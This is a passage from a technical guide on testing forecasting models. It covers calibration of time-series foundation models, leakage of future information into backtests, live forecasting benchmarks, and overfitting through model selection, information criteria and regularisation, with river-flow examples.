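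The foundation models were better calibrated on five of the six datasets, with no consistent tendency to be overconfident or underconfident. ARIMA and N-BEATS mostly gave intervals that were too wide. Every model was overconfident on the patents dataset, the only one with monthly data.

The margin over ARIMA is probably overstated. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been on artificial data made of independent normal noise, where a correctly fitted ARIMA model should be almost perfectly calibrated. Something in the set-up, rather than the method itself, may have widened the intervals on the real data too. In addition, the pretraining data for Moirai 2.0 and YingLong included the Walmart data.

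Calibration got worse when models had to produce 256-step forecasts in blocks, feeding each block back in as if it were data. All of these models became overconfident, especially with short blocks. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without feeding their output back in, tended to be better calibrated.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports less favourable results from a larger test, which covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations. Adler and colleagues had pooled all horizons, so intervals that were too narrow at one horizon could offset intervals that were too wide at another. Measuring each horizon separately raised the measured calibration error by 40 per cent on average. The 80 per cent intervals of one model, Sundial, contained only 40 per cent of outcomes. Errors in high and low forecasts also cancelled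 out. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27 per cent of outcomes fell below its 10 per cent quantile, although its overall calibration looked good.

Users can partly correct such errors without retraining the model. If only 77 per cent of past outcomes fell inside the 90 per cent intervals, they can take a wider pair of quantiles and label it the 90 per cent interval. In the 2026 study, corrections based on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled error on later ones by 37 per cent on average, but the error at individual horizons by only 19 per cent. A single correction for all horizons can't widen the intervals at one and narrow them at another. Choosing the correction data at random from the whole period increased the reduction in pooled error from 37 to 67 per cent, but someone forecasting from past data alone can't do this.

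## Keeping information about the future out of the test

A test on past data is fair only if each forecast uses nothing that became available after its origin. Using later information is called leakage, and it usually makes a method look more accurate than it will be in use. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the inputs to a forecast contain later information, from parametric leakage, where the model was trained on data that included the outcomes, so its parameters already reflect them.

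Leakage is hard to rule out in a rolling-origin test because data are supposed to move from the test set to the training set as the origin advances, so a programmer can't simply keep the two sets apart. Hewamalage and colleagues add that outsiders often have to trust that the software performs the steps in the right order.

Future information can enter a test by five main routes:

| Route | Example from river forecasting | Prevention |
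|---|---|---|
| Processing the whole series before splitting it | Smoothing all 240 months, then testing on the last 24 | Repeat the processing at each origin, using only data up to that point |
| Cutting overlapping windows before splitting | Dividing twelve-month windows at random into training and test data | Split first, then cut the windows, and leave a gap |
| Using inputs not known at the origin | Forecasting March's flow from March's measured rain | Use the rain forecast issued at the origin |
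| Using revised data | Forecasting from flows that the gauging agency corrected a year later | Keep the figures as first published |
| Training on a correlated series from the test period | Including a neighbouring river's flows for the test years | End every training series before the test period |

### Processing the whole series first

Forecasters often smooth a series, rescale it or split it into components before fitting a model. If they do this to the whole record, the processed values before the forecast origin depend on observations after it.

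Suppose the flows in November, December and January were 30, 34 and 41 m³/s. A centred three-month average gives December the value (30 + 34 + 41)/3 = 35. Anyone who has that value at the end of December can calculate January's flow exactly, as 3 × 35 − 30 − 34 = 41. A flexible model can learn this relation from the training data without anyone noticing. An average of October, November and December would avoid the problem because it uses no flows from after December.

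Hewamalage and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated random walk, where no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. They used empirical mode decomposition, which splits a series into waves, from fast to slow, plus a smooth remainder. They forecast each wave with a random forest and the remainder with ARIMA, up to 20 steps ahead from each of 50 origins.

| Method | RMSE | p-value for the difference from naive |
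|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 3.46 | |
| Decomposition repeated at each origin | 5.65 | 0.000002 |
| Decomposition of the whole series | 3.12 | 0.067 |

Without the leak, the method had an RMSE of 5.65, which was 63 per cent higher than the naive forecast's. With the leak, its RMSE fell to 3.12, 10 per cent below the naive forecast's. The leak was the only difference between the two set-ups, and it was enough to make a bad method look like the best one. Most of the leaked information comes through the slow waves, because a slow wave fitted to the full series already bends towards the series' future values. The leaked method's small lead over the naive forecast could still be luck (p = 0.067).

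Rescaling probably leaks less information about the future than smoothing, which mixes some of the future into every value. If a forecaster scales flows to run from 0 to 1 across the full record, and the training data never exceed 0.6, the scaling reveals only that a larger flow comes later. Hewamalage and colleagues name three recent papers that appear to have decomposed or normalised the whole series before splitting it. They warn that descriptive features of a series, such as those some software packages calculate automatically, also leak information when they are calculated from the full record. Recalculating them at every origin avoids this but can take a lot of computing.

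Two simple checks can catch such mistakes. One is to run the entire procedure on many simulated random walks. A method that reliably beats the naive forecast there must be using later data. The other is to overwrite every value after the origin with nonsense and forecast again. If the forecast changes, some step has used those values. Neither check helps with a model that someone else has already trained on the outcomes.

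### Cutting windows before splitting

Neural networks for forecasting usually train on short windows, such as ten days of temperatures followed by the day to be predicted. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. If someone randomly splits these windows into training and test data, nearly every test outcome also appears as an input in some training window.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested the effect of cutting before splitting. They used one series of 1,462 daily mean temperatures from 2013 to 2017 and an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory along the sequence. They compared two divisions in time order with ten-fold cross-validation and ran each set-up ten times. The table shows how much cutting first lowered the RMSE, as a percentage of the RMSE from splitting first.

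| Division of the data | One day ahead (windows of 3, 7 and 10 days) | Two days ahead | Three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% test | 0.2 to 2.3 | −2.5 | 2.6 |
| 70% training, 10% validation, 20% test | 1.9 to 4.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 3.7 to 7.2 | 19.3 | 20.5 |

The small effect in the time-ordered divisions makes sense because a window that straddles the boundary mostly gives the test forecasts earlier temperatures, which a real forecaster would also have. In cross-validation, however, some training windows come after the test data and contain the test outcomes.

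The jump beyond one day ahead also makes sense. This network is purely autoregressive because it sees only a fixed window of past values, and the argument for using cross-validation with such models applies only to forecasts one step ahead.

The size of the jump is less convincing. Albelali and Ahmed describe their folds as consecutive blocks. If so, only about ten of the roughly 1,300 training windows in a fold would contain outcomes from the test block. The results were also erratic. At two days ahead, the leak-free runs averaged an RMSE of 2.09, with a standard deviation of 0.47. With the leak, the RMSE was lower at two days ahead (1.68) than at one day ahead (1.86), although the longer forecast should be harder. The study is good evidence that the order of the steps matters in cross-validation, but it used only one temperature series, so it can't show how much error to expect elsewhere.

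Albelali and Ahmed recommend splitting first and leaving a gap where folds still touch.

### Inputs and corrections that arrive late

Measured rain is an obvious example of an input that a forecaster would not have, but an input can also be just a few hours too late. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day, so nobody can run it before midnight. Users who work from nine to five would first see the forecast on the morning of the day it predicts, which makes it a same-day forecast in practice.

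Revised data cause a similar problem that is harder to notice, because the dates look right. Agencies usually calculate river flow from the water level, and may correct months of flows after remeasuring the channel. A test that starts from the corrected December flow gives the model a better starting point than any forecaster had in December. The inputs should therefore be the figures available at the origin. The forecast can reasonably be scored against the corrected figure, since it is the better estimate of the actual flow, as long as the forecaster decides this in advance.

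Such a test is only possible if someone kept the old figures. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes a platform for testing electricity forecasts. The platform stores every version of each value, so researchers can reconstruct the data available to a model at any moment. Someone forecasting a single river can do the same by saving each download with its date.

### Learning from a correlated series

A model can learn about a test period from other series that cover it, even if none of the test series are in its training data. Suppose the forecast errors on two neighbouring rivers have a correlation of ρ because the forecasts miss the same storms. Knowing the error on one river can reduce the RMSE on the other to √(1 − ρ²) times its original size. If ρ is 0.8, the RMSE falls by 40 per cent.

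*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz with a similar result. They forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro in 2024 with a model trained only on other transport series, such as bus and train passengers. The MAE was 439 when those series stopped before the test period, and 43 per cent lower, at 248, when they continued to the end of it.

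Nearly all of those series were highly correlated with the metro, so this was close to a worst case. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran another test with a smaller share of related series. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices from countries such as Germany and Japan, and had it forecast the American S&P 500 index in 2020. In one training set the seven indices ended in December 2019, before the Covid crash, and in the other they continued through 2020.

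Up to 1 May 2020, the average error over ten training runs was about 217 index points without the crash data and 190 with them. The leaked version did better in eight of the ten runs. For the rest of the year the two versions were almost equal, at 108.3 and 108.7. The network had apparently learned the shape of the crash from the other markets, even though the leaked data made up less than 1 per cent of its training data. But all ten runs cover the same crash, so they can't show how large the effect usually is.

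Series without proper dates can cause the same problem by accident. Hewamalage and colleagues mention the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, where the series were not aligned in time, so the training part of one series could cover the same months as the test part of another.

### Why pretrained models are hard to test

Forecasters who train a model from scratch control its training data, but a time-series foundation model has already been trained on data that someone else chose, often including many of the public datasets that researchers also use for testing.

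Meyer and colleagues traced how the developers of 22 foundation models had used 401 datasets. Only 6 per cent of the datasets, or about 24, had never been used to train any of the models. One dataset of Australian electricity demand was used to pretrain Lag-Llama and Timer, was split between training and testing for Moirai, and served as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM, so it can't be used to rank all five models fairly.

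Checking for overlap sounds like a matter of comparing lists, but datasets change as people copy them:

- **Names change.** One set of electricity records appears in different collections as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL".
- **Values change.** A dataset called "Elecdemand" is part of the Australian demand data divided by 1,000.
- **The same name can cover different data.** Two collections contain a 2015 car-ride dataset from the same source, but one has Uber rides and the other has Lyft rides.
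- **Time steps change.** Chronos trained on solar power from all US states at five-minute and hourly steps. The benchmark GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama part at steps of ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week.

An auditor therefore has to compare the numbers themselves, allowing for rescaling, resampling and filled gaps, which requires access to the training data. The developers of TiRex and Toto noticed the solar overlap and left the data out as a precaution. Sundial's developers said they had removed overlaps with GIFT-Eval but did not list them. Automatic detection would require determining from a trained model whether a given series was in its training data. Shchur and colleagues call this an open problem even for language models, and harder still for numerical data.

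Shchur and colleagues' benchmark, fev-bench, relies on developers to report which tasks overlap with their models' training data. Of its 100 tasks, 28 had a reported overlap for Moirai 2.0, ten for TimesFM 2.5 and none for Chronos-2. Shchur and colleagues replace a model's score on each affected task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. This keeps all models on the same 100 tasks and removes the reward for training on the test data. The ranking of the other models stayed the same when they left out Moirai 2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had a reported overlap.

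They do not count it as leakage if a model was trained on the same data at a different time step. Meyer and colleagues think it should count, and their argument is stronger. A day's average flow is the average of its 24 hourly flows, so a model trained on the hourly record has been trained on all the information in the daily one.

It is not clear how much this inflates published scores. In an experiment summarised by Meyer and colleagues, GIFT-Eval compared a version of Moirai trained on a small part of the test data with a version trained on none of it. The version trained on test data had a lower MAPE, by 4 percentage points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. This is only weak evidence that larger models memorise more, because the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data. The averages may also be wrong, because the published table repeats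 the same figures for two different datasets. Meyer and colleagues say that researchers have shown a significant effect only in isolated cases, and that the effect of correlated series is still largely unknown.

One proposal for a clean test has two requirements. The test data must be so new that no model could have trained on them, and the test period must start after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. A dataset that meets both requirements today will no longer meet them once new models train on it.

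### Lodging forecasts before the outcomes exist

The most reliable remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone can know the outcome. *TS-Arena* sets out a protocol for this, which works as follows for ten series of German electricity consumption measured every 15 minutes:

1. At 08:00 UTC each day, the platform opens a round and announces the series, the horizon and the deadline.
2. It supplies the latest 1,000 observations of each series, up to that moment.
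3. Participants run their models and upload forecasts for the next 24 hours, which is 96 values per series.
4. The platform closes the round at 08:14, before the next observation arrives, and rejects late entries.
5. When all 96 outcomes are in, it calculates the errors. New rounds open in the meantime.

If forecasts are submitted before the test period begins, the training data can't contain the outcomes or any correlated series from that period. The deadline also has to come before the values become public, which can happen earlier than the time they apply to. For example, an auction sets day-ahead electricity prices the day before delivery, so a forecast submitted an hour before delivery would not test the model's accuracy. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest also collects sub-seasonal weather forecasts before the outcomes are known.

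The platform's first published results are backtests on 2025 data, not forecasts submitted in advance. To limit leakage, the team entered each model only in rounds after its release date. The backtest covered 186 electricity series and more than 5,000 rounds, with horizons of one or three days.

| Method | Rounds | Average MASE | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 3,319 | **0.682** | 1270 |
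| FlowState | 2,411 | 0.710 | 1214 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 5,090 | 0.723 | 1214 |
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 0.732 | **1289** |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 0.975 | 922 |
| VisionTS++ (base) | 2,422 | 1.026 | 862 |
| Moving average | 5,089 | 1.431 | 609 |

The MASE averages don't rank the models fairly because they cover different rounds. Chronos-2 was released on 17 October 2025 and tested only on the last weeks of the year, which may have been harder or easier to forecast than the rest. The Elo rating avoids part of this problem because it uses only rounds that both models in a pair entered. Chronos-2 is rated slightly higher than TiRex, but their uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. The gap between the best foundation models and the seasonal naive forecast is much larger than those ranges. The release-date rule makes it unlikely that leakage explains that gap, although the team may have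 used figures that the data providers had since corrected.

Impermanent, the continuing test by Garza and colleagues, works in a similar way. It covers counts such as new issues and code updates for 400 popular GitHub projects, at intervals from an hour to a month. Garza and colleagues leave out the most recent forecast origin each time because its counts may still be incomplete. To combine the series, they divide each method's MASE by the MASE of a forecast that is always zero, so the figures are not comparable with those from TS-Arena. In the snapshot to 12 February 2026, the median ratio was 0.609 for TimesFM, between 0.75 and 0.79 for TiRex, Moirai and Chronos, 1.272 for the seasonal naive forecast, and 3.157 for ARIMA.

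Values above 1 mean that the seasonal naive forecast and ARIMA typically did worse than forecasting no activity at all. A forecast of zero can score well because many such counts are often zero and MASE favours the median. The snapshot is very early, with only four or five origins for each time step. Some of the forecasts were probably made after the fact, since the first monthly origin, 1 October 2025, is earlier than the release of Chronos-2.

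*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields, including weather, air quality and river flow, and scores each model only on values published after the model joined the benchmark. Of the eight foundation models compared, Chronos-2 had the best CRPS on three older benchmarks with fixed historical data. But on about a month of new data, Moirai 2.0 ranked first, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 were near the bottom.

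The datasets, horizons and dates also differ between the older benchmarks and the new test, so leakage in the older benchmarks isn't the only possible explanation for the different results. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 were also the two best models in the new test when Wen and colleagues measured RMSE. One possible explanation for the difference between the RMSE and CRPS results is that the platform treats a model that supplies only a point forecast as completely certain, which would give even an accurate model a poor CRPS. The lead also changed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS over four weekly CRPS rankings, and a month of data is too little to settle the order.

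### What live tests cost

Live tests are slow. A daily forecast of electricity consumption gives 365 results a year, but a twelve-month forecast of river flow gives only one non-overlapping result. Five independent results would take five years, and by then the models would be obsolete. Shchur and colleagues argue that waiting even a few months makes live tests unsuitable for developing models, because developers need to see quickly where a change helped. Keeping the test data secret is faster, but the organisers then have to limit the number of entries and hide the errors on individual series, so developers can't see where their models fail.

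Live tests are also narrow, because they need data that arrive promptly and without interruption. The TS-Arena backtest used only electricity series, with no other inputs, such as weather. The team also left out power generation from coal and gas, which stays at zero for long periods and then jumps, so the results don't cover some of the hardest series. By comparison, fev-bench covers seven fields, and 46 of its 100 tasks include additional inputs. Wen and colleagues collected 17 datasets but could report results for only ten, because the other seven had gaps.

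Every three months, *TS-Arena* publishes an archive of past rounds, with the data the models received, their forecasts and the outcomes. A developer can test a new model on it without waiting for new rounds, provided that all the model's training data end before the earliest round used. This is a compromise, because it again depends on the developer knowing and honestly reporting what the model trained on.

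Someone choosing a model for one river can reasonably start with broad historical benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, then test the shortlisted models on the river's own record from after their training data end. If only a year or two of such data exists, the one-month-ahead results will be informative long before the twelve-month ones. The forecaster can also start saving dated forecasts from each candidate immediately, which takes little effort and provides a clean test as the months pass.

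## How overfitting arises and how to limit it

Overfitting, or fitting a model to chance patterns in the training data, is most likely when the model has many parameters and few observations to estimate them from. A forecaster can also overfit with very simple models by trying many of them and keeping the one that happens to fit best.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a forecaster predicts a river's summer flow, y, from conditions in spring, x. The flow is y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the best possible prediction and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The forecaster doesn't know f and estimates it with a model, f̂, fitted to past years. A different set of years would have given a different f̂. Averaged over the possible training records, the expected squared error for a new year is

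E(y − f̂)² = σ² + (E f̂ − f)² + Var(f̂)

No model can remove the noise, σ². The middle term is the squared bias, which is large when the model is too simple, for example when a straight line is fitted to a curved relation. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the predictions would change from one training record to another.

In a linear regression with p coefficients and n observations, the variance averages pσ²/n. Least squares also pulls the predictions towards the noise in the training data, which lowers the in-sample error by the same amount. With B for the average squared bias, the expected mean squared errors are

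in-sample: σ² + B − pσ²/n

on new outcomes at the same values of x: σ² + B + pσ²/n

The table shows a hypothetical case with 30 years of data and σ² = 10, in which each extra predictor removes less bias than the one before.

| Coefficients | Squared bias | Variance | In-sample MSE | MSE on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 9.3 | **12.7** |
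| 8 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** | 15.0 |

Adding a coefficient can't raise in-sample error, because least squares could set it to zero and fit as well as before. But the error on new outcomes falls only while the extra coefficients reduce bias more than they increase variance.

The model with 15 coefficients is the true model and has no bias, yet it forecasts worse than the model with three. The same thing can happen with a single parameter. In the earlier river example, 80 per cent of each month's departure from normal carried over to the next month. If the figure were only 10 per cent, ignoring the carry-over would add about 1.0 per cent to the one-month-ahead MSE. Estimating the carry-over from 60 months of data would add about 1.7 per cent, because the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.13 around a true value of 0.1. It would be better to assume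 no carry-over until the record reached about 100 months.

Including a predictor generally improves forecasts on average only if its true coefficient is larger than the standard error of the estimate. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* derives a threshold for keeping a predictor and finds that it applies both to stationary series and to series that change after the fitted data end.

The best model size depends on the length of the record. Burnham and Anderson (2004) assume in *Multimodel Inference* that real data contain a few large effects and many smaller ones, and that a forecaster can reliably estimate about one parameter for every 10 to 20 observations. Thirty years of annual data would support two or three parameters.

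### AIC, AICc and BIC

The two error formulas above differ by 2pσ²/n, so a forecaster can correct the in-sample error by adding that amount. The Akaike information criterion, which appeared earlier in its form for normal errors, extends this idea to any model with a likelihood, L, which is the probability (or density) that the fitted model gives to the observed data. With K for the number of estimated parameters, the three common criteria are

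AIC = −2 ln L + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

BIC = −2 ln L + K ln n

Lower values are better. K includes the intercept and the error variance. If the errors are independent and normal, −2 ln L equals n ln(SSE/n) plus a constant, where SSE is the sum of squared residuals.

**AIC** estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. For a time-series model with likelihood L, −ln L is the sum of the one-step logarithmic scores on the training data. Akaike showed that this sum is too low as an estimate for new data, on average by about K, the number of estimated parameters. He added K to correct for this and doubled the result for historical reasons, which gives AIC = −2 ln L + 2K. The correction assumes a large sample and a reasonably good model, but none of the candidate models has to be true.

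AICc corrects AIC for small samples. According to the textbook chapter *Selecting predictors*, AIC tends to select too many predictors when the series is short. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless the number of observations is more than about 40 times the number of estimated parameters in the largest candidate model.

**BIC**, the Bayesian information criterion, is instead designed to find the candidate model closest to reality, or the simplest of the closest ones if several are tied. With a fixed set of candidates and independent observations, the probability that BIC selects this model approaches 1 as the data accumulate. The original derivation assumed that the true model was among the candidates, but Burnham and Anderson explain that later derivations don't need this assumption.

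Suppose a forecaster has 30 summers of flow data. One model uses only the spring snowpack and has three parameters (intercept, slope and error variance). The other adds five predictors.

| | 3 parameters | 8 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SSE | 300 | **240** |
| n ln(SSE/n) | 69.1 | **62.4** |
| AIC | **75.1** | 78.4 |
| AICc | **76.0** | 85.2 |
| BIC | **79.3** | 89.6 |

The larger model fits better but has a worse score on AIC, AICc and BIC. Its SSE is 240, 20 per cent below the smaller model's 300, but adding five useless predictors would lower the SSE to about 246 on average. For a better score than the smaller model, the larger model would need an SSE below 215 on AIC, 176 on AICc or 170 on BIC.

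Burnham and Anderson use exp(−Δ/2) to convert a difference of Δ into relative support for the two models. The odds for the smaller model are about 5 to 1 under AIC and about 100 to 1 under AICc. AICc is the right choice here because n is less than four times the larger K.

With eight or more observations, BIC penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC, because ln n is then greater than 2. A model with one useless extra parameter beats the correct smaller model on AIC about 16 per cent of the time, however long the record. On BIC, this happens about 7 per cent of the time with 30 observations and 2 per cent with 240. However, BIC can leave out small but real effects in short records. Burnham and Anderson favour AIC for most real data, but accept that BIC does better when a few large effects explain everything. For forecasting, AICc seems the better default, because the forecaster needs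 accurate predictions more than the correct list of predictors.

### When the criteria are not comparable

Only differences in AIC between models of the same data are meaningful. If the forecaster in the example measured flow in litres per second instead of cubic metres per second, every AIC would rise by 414, but the differences between the models would stay the same.

Some ARIMA models change the data internally, which is harder to notice. They use differencing, which replaces the monthly values with the changes from one month to the next. This shortens the series by at least one value, so their AIC can't be compared with that of an undifferenced model. Hyndsight's *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, a post on a statistics blog, explains that a popular R function therefore uses a separate test for differencing and AIC only to choose the other terms. AIC also can't be used to choose between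 ARIMA and exponential smoothing, because they treat the start of the series differently. Even when two such models are mathematically equivalent, their AIC values differ.

Transforming the outcome causes a similar problem. R-bloggers' *Comparing additive and multiplicative regressions using AIC in R* points out that a model of log flow and a model of flow have AIC values on different scales. Adding 2 Σ ln y to the log model's AIC converts it to the original scale. For 30 flows with a geometric mean of 30 m³/s, this adds 204, far more than the differences between the models above.

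Software can also produce different values for the same model. In *AIC calculations* (2023), one R function gives a regression an AIC of 275.6 and another gives it −8.2, because only one includes the constant. Forecasters should therefore calculate all the values with the same function or by hand. The criteria also assume that the software maximised the likelihood, so they make little sense for a model fitted by minimising MAPE. According to *Estimating Error and Selecting Models*, random forests and boosted trees have no likelihood.

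### Information criteria or validation error

Validation error avoids these restrictions. It works for any type of model and any horizon, whereas minimising AIC corresponds, in large samples, to minimising the one-step-ahead forecast error. But validation leaves less data for fitting, and the result depends on what happened in the validation period.

The evidence on whether AIC or validation on withheld data works better is mixed. *On the Disagreement of Forecasting Model Selection Criteria* compares them on more than 90,000 real series, with up to 15 exponential smoothing models for each. Validation on the last part of the training data, equal in length to the forecast horizon, gave the most accurate forecasts overall. Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, found that AIC did slightly better on average than withheld data for the same family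 of methods. Both differences are too small to determine which approach to use for a particular series, and neither study covers neural networks or regressions with outside predictors.

The larger study also found that choosing by in-sample error alone gave significantly better forecasts in some cases with seasonal series. This goes against the principle in Armstrong's checklist that nobody should select a time-series model by its fit to past data. One possible reason is the heavy penalty on seasonal models. A monthly seasonal pattern needs 12 starting values and a smoothing parameter, which together add 26 to AIC, or only 2 if the forecaster doesn't count the starting values. Snyder and Ord discuss arguments for both ways of counting.

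The larger study also found that avoiding the worst models mattered more than frequently picking the best one. Two criteria could often select different models and still produce forecasts of similar accuracy. So if AICc and validation error favor different models of similar accuracy, the choice may matter little. A very poor result on either measure is a more useful warning than a difference in which model they favor.

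### Overfitting by search

A forecaster can overfit without ever fitting a large model. Suppose a river has only seven years of data, and the forecaster looks for a single predictor of its summer flow. With seven independent, normally distributed observations, a useless predictor has a correlation above 0.75 in size 5 per cent of the time. If there are 100 independent useless predictors, the probability that at least one passes this threshold is

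1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

The best of the 100 useless predictors typically has a correlation of about 0.89, so it appears to explain about 80 per cent of the variance. A longer record makes the false correlations smaller but doesn't remove the problem. With 30 years, the 5 per cent threshold drops to 0.36 and the best predictor's correlation typically drops to 0.48, but the chance that at least one predictor passes is still 99.4 per cent. Autocorrelation makes the problem worse, because two smooth series can easily rise and fall together by chance.

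Information criteria don't correct for the search for predictors if K counts only those in the final model. With 30 years of data, adding the best of 100 useless predictors typically lowers AIC by about 6 and BIC by more than 4. Burnham and Anderson don't consider it reasonable to fit more than a million models to between 60 and 200 observations, as some studies have done. They prefer a short list of models with a scientific reason behind each, though they allow larger searches when prediction is the only aim.

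### Why screening can defeat cross-validation

Cross-validation tests each prediction on data left out of the fit, but it doesn't protect against overfitting if the forecaster has already screened the predictors on all the data. In the seven-year example, the forecaster picks the best of the 100 predictors, then leaves out one year at a time, refits the slope on the other six and predicts the missing year. The predictor was chosen because it matched all seven years, including the one left out, so it will usually predict that year well too.

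In this example, the squared error in cross-validation is typically about a third of the squared error from forecasting the mean. In new years, it would be about twice the squared error from forecasting the mean, because the predictor is useless and its large coefficient only adds noise.

This has happened in published research. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes work by Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) on gene data with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 predictors. Cross-validation after screening the predictors gave error rates close to zero, but error rates on held-out samples were 15 to 20 per cent higher. In one case, the error rate was zero even after the class labels had been scrambled, which left nothing to predict. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* found that a fairly large number of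 later papers still had this problem.

A milder bias remains even when the forecaster keeps the validation data out of both screening and fitting. Suppose 20 models all have a true MSE of 100, and each validation estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 81 on average, so the chosen model looks 19 per cent better than it is. Similar models usually make similar errors, which reduces the bias. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the lowest averages about 94. Validation scores can still help the forecaster choose a model, but the chosen model's score is too optimistic as an estimate of its accuracy. Judging whether that model is really better than the runner-up requires a formal test.

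### Ways to limit overfitting

Regularisation means restricting a model's freedom to follow its training data. One form is shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression does this by minimising

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σβ²

where the β are the coefficients, usually excluding the intercept, and a larger λ shrinks them more. The lasso uses Σ|β| instead of Σβ² and can set some coefficients to exactly zero. The forecaster first puts the predictors on a common scale, using only the training data, so that the penalty doesn't depend on their units.

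Shrinkage adds bias but reduces variance. If an unbiased estimate of β has variance v, multiplying it by c gives an expected squared error of

(1 − c)²β² + c²v

This is lowest when c = β²/(β² + v). For the river with 10 per cent carry-over and 60 months of data, the best c is about 0.38. The shrunken estimate then adds about 0.6 per cent to the forecast's MSE, compared with 1.0 per cent for ignoring the carry-over and 1.7 per cent for the ordinary estimate. In practice, β is unknown, so forecasters choose λ by validation, and a poor choice of λ can remove some or all of this gain.

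Shrinkage is especially useful when the number of parameters grows quickly. Paredes-Vázquez, Balsa-Canto and Banga (2025), in *Identification of dynamic models of microbial communities*, describe models in which every species can affect every other. Ten species need about 100 interaction coefficients, which often have to be estimated from sparse time series. Their procedure combines regularisation with tests on held-out data.

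Early stopping can also limit overfitting in neural networks. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, and the forecaster measures the validation error along the way. When that error stops falling, the forecaster ends training and keeps the parameters that gave the lowest error.

A linear regression fitted in small steps from zero shows why stopping early limits overfitting. After t steps, the coefficient of a pattern in the predictors has moved a fraction 1 − (1 − a)ᵗ of the way to its least-squares value, where a is larger for patterns that account for more of the variation in the predictors. After 20 steps, the coefficient has moved 88 per cent of the way if a = 0.1 but only 18 per cent if a = 0.01. Stopping there has much the same effect as shrinkage, because it mostly keeps the coefficients of the weaker patterns close to zero, and these are the hardest to estimate.

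Neither remedy corrects a biased search, so the forecaster has to repeat any screening inside each fold, or at each origin in a rolling-origin test, using only that round's training data. In the seven-year example, the forecaster would choose the best of the 100 predictors again from each set of six years. Different predictors will often come out best in different rounds, which is a sign that the selection is unstable. Dropping predictors that hardly vary is less dangerous because it doesn't use the outcomes, but in a forecasting test it should still use only data up to the origin.

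Finally, the forecaster must not use the test data for screening, setting λ or deciding when to stop. If they change the model after a disappointing test score, the next score on the same data will be optimistic, and only newer data can provide a clean estimate.

### Why very large models can still forecast well

Some modern models have far more parameters than training observations and still predict new data well. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent, in which the error on new data falls as the number of parameters grows, rises to a peak near the point where the model can fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. This seems to contradict the table at the start of the section, where the error only rises after its minimum.

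*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the experiments that had shown this pattern outside neural networks. In the decision-tree experiment, the model first gained parameters by growing a single tree until it could grow no further, and then by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Growing a tree can eventually increase the error, but averaging more trees steadily reduces variance. When Curth and colleagues switched from growing to averaging earlier, the peak moved or disappeared. They found the same kind of switch in an experiment with boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors.

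The switch in linear regression is harder to see. With more predictors than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and the experiment used the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Curth and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to compressing the predictors into as many combinations as there are observations, without using the outcomes, and fitting one coefficient per combination. Adding predictors can improve the combinations but doesn't increase the number of fitted coefficients.

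The raw number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how freely a model can follow its training data. In ridge regression, too, a model with ten uncorrelated predictors on a common scale has only about five effective parameters when λ is chosen to halve every coefficient. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against a measure of effective parameters, the double-descent curves took on a more traditional U-shape. They didn't test deep neural networks, so their explanation may not cover the largest models.

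Developers estimate the parameters of a pretrained forecasting model from a very large number of series. Someone who applies the model to a 240-month river record without further training estimates no parameters from that record, so comparing the number of parameters with the 240 months makes little sense. The model may still be biased for that river if the river's flow behaves differently from the training series.

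The risk of overfitting returns if the forecaster fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on the river's own data. A large model can then fit random noise in those 240 months, so early stopping and a separate test period matter again. Even without fine-tuning, trying 20 pretrained models on the same validation months and reporting the best score overstates accuracy, just as it does with 20 regressions.

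## Overfitting in environmental prediction

Environmental forecasters often have a few dozen years of data and very many possible predictors. In *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction*, DelSole (2010) writes that seasonal climate forecasters have 50 to 150 years of records and thousands of possible predictors, because sea temperature, air pressure, wind and snow cover all vary by place and month.

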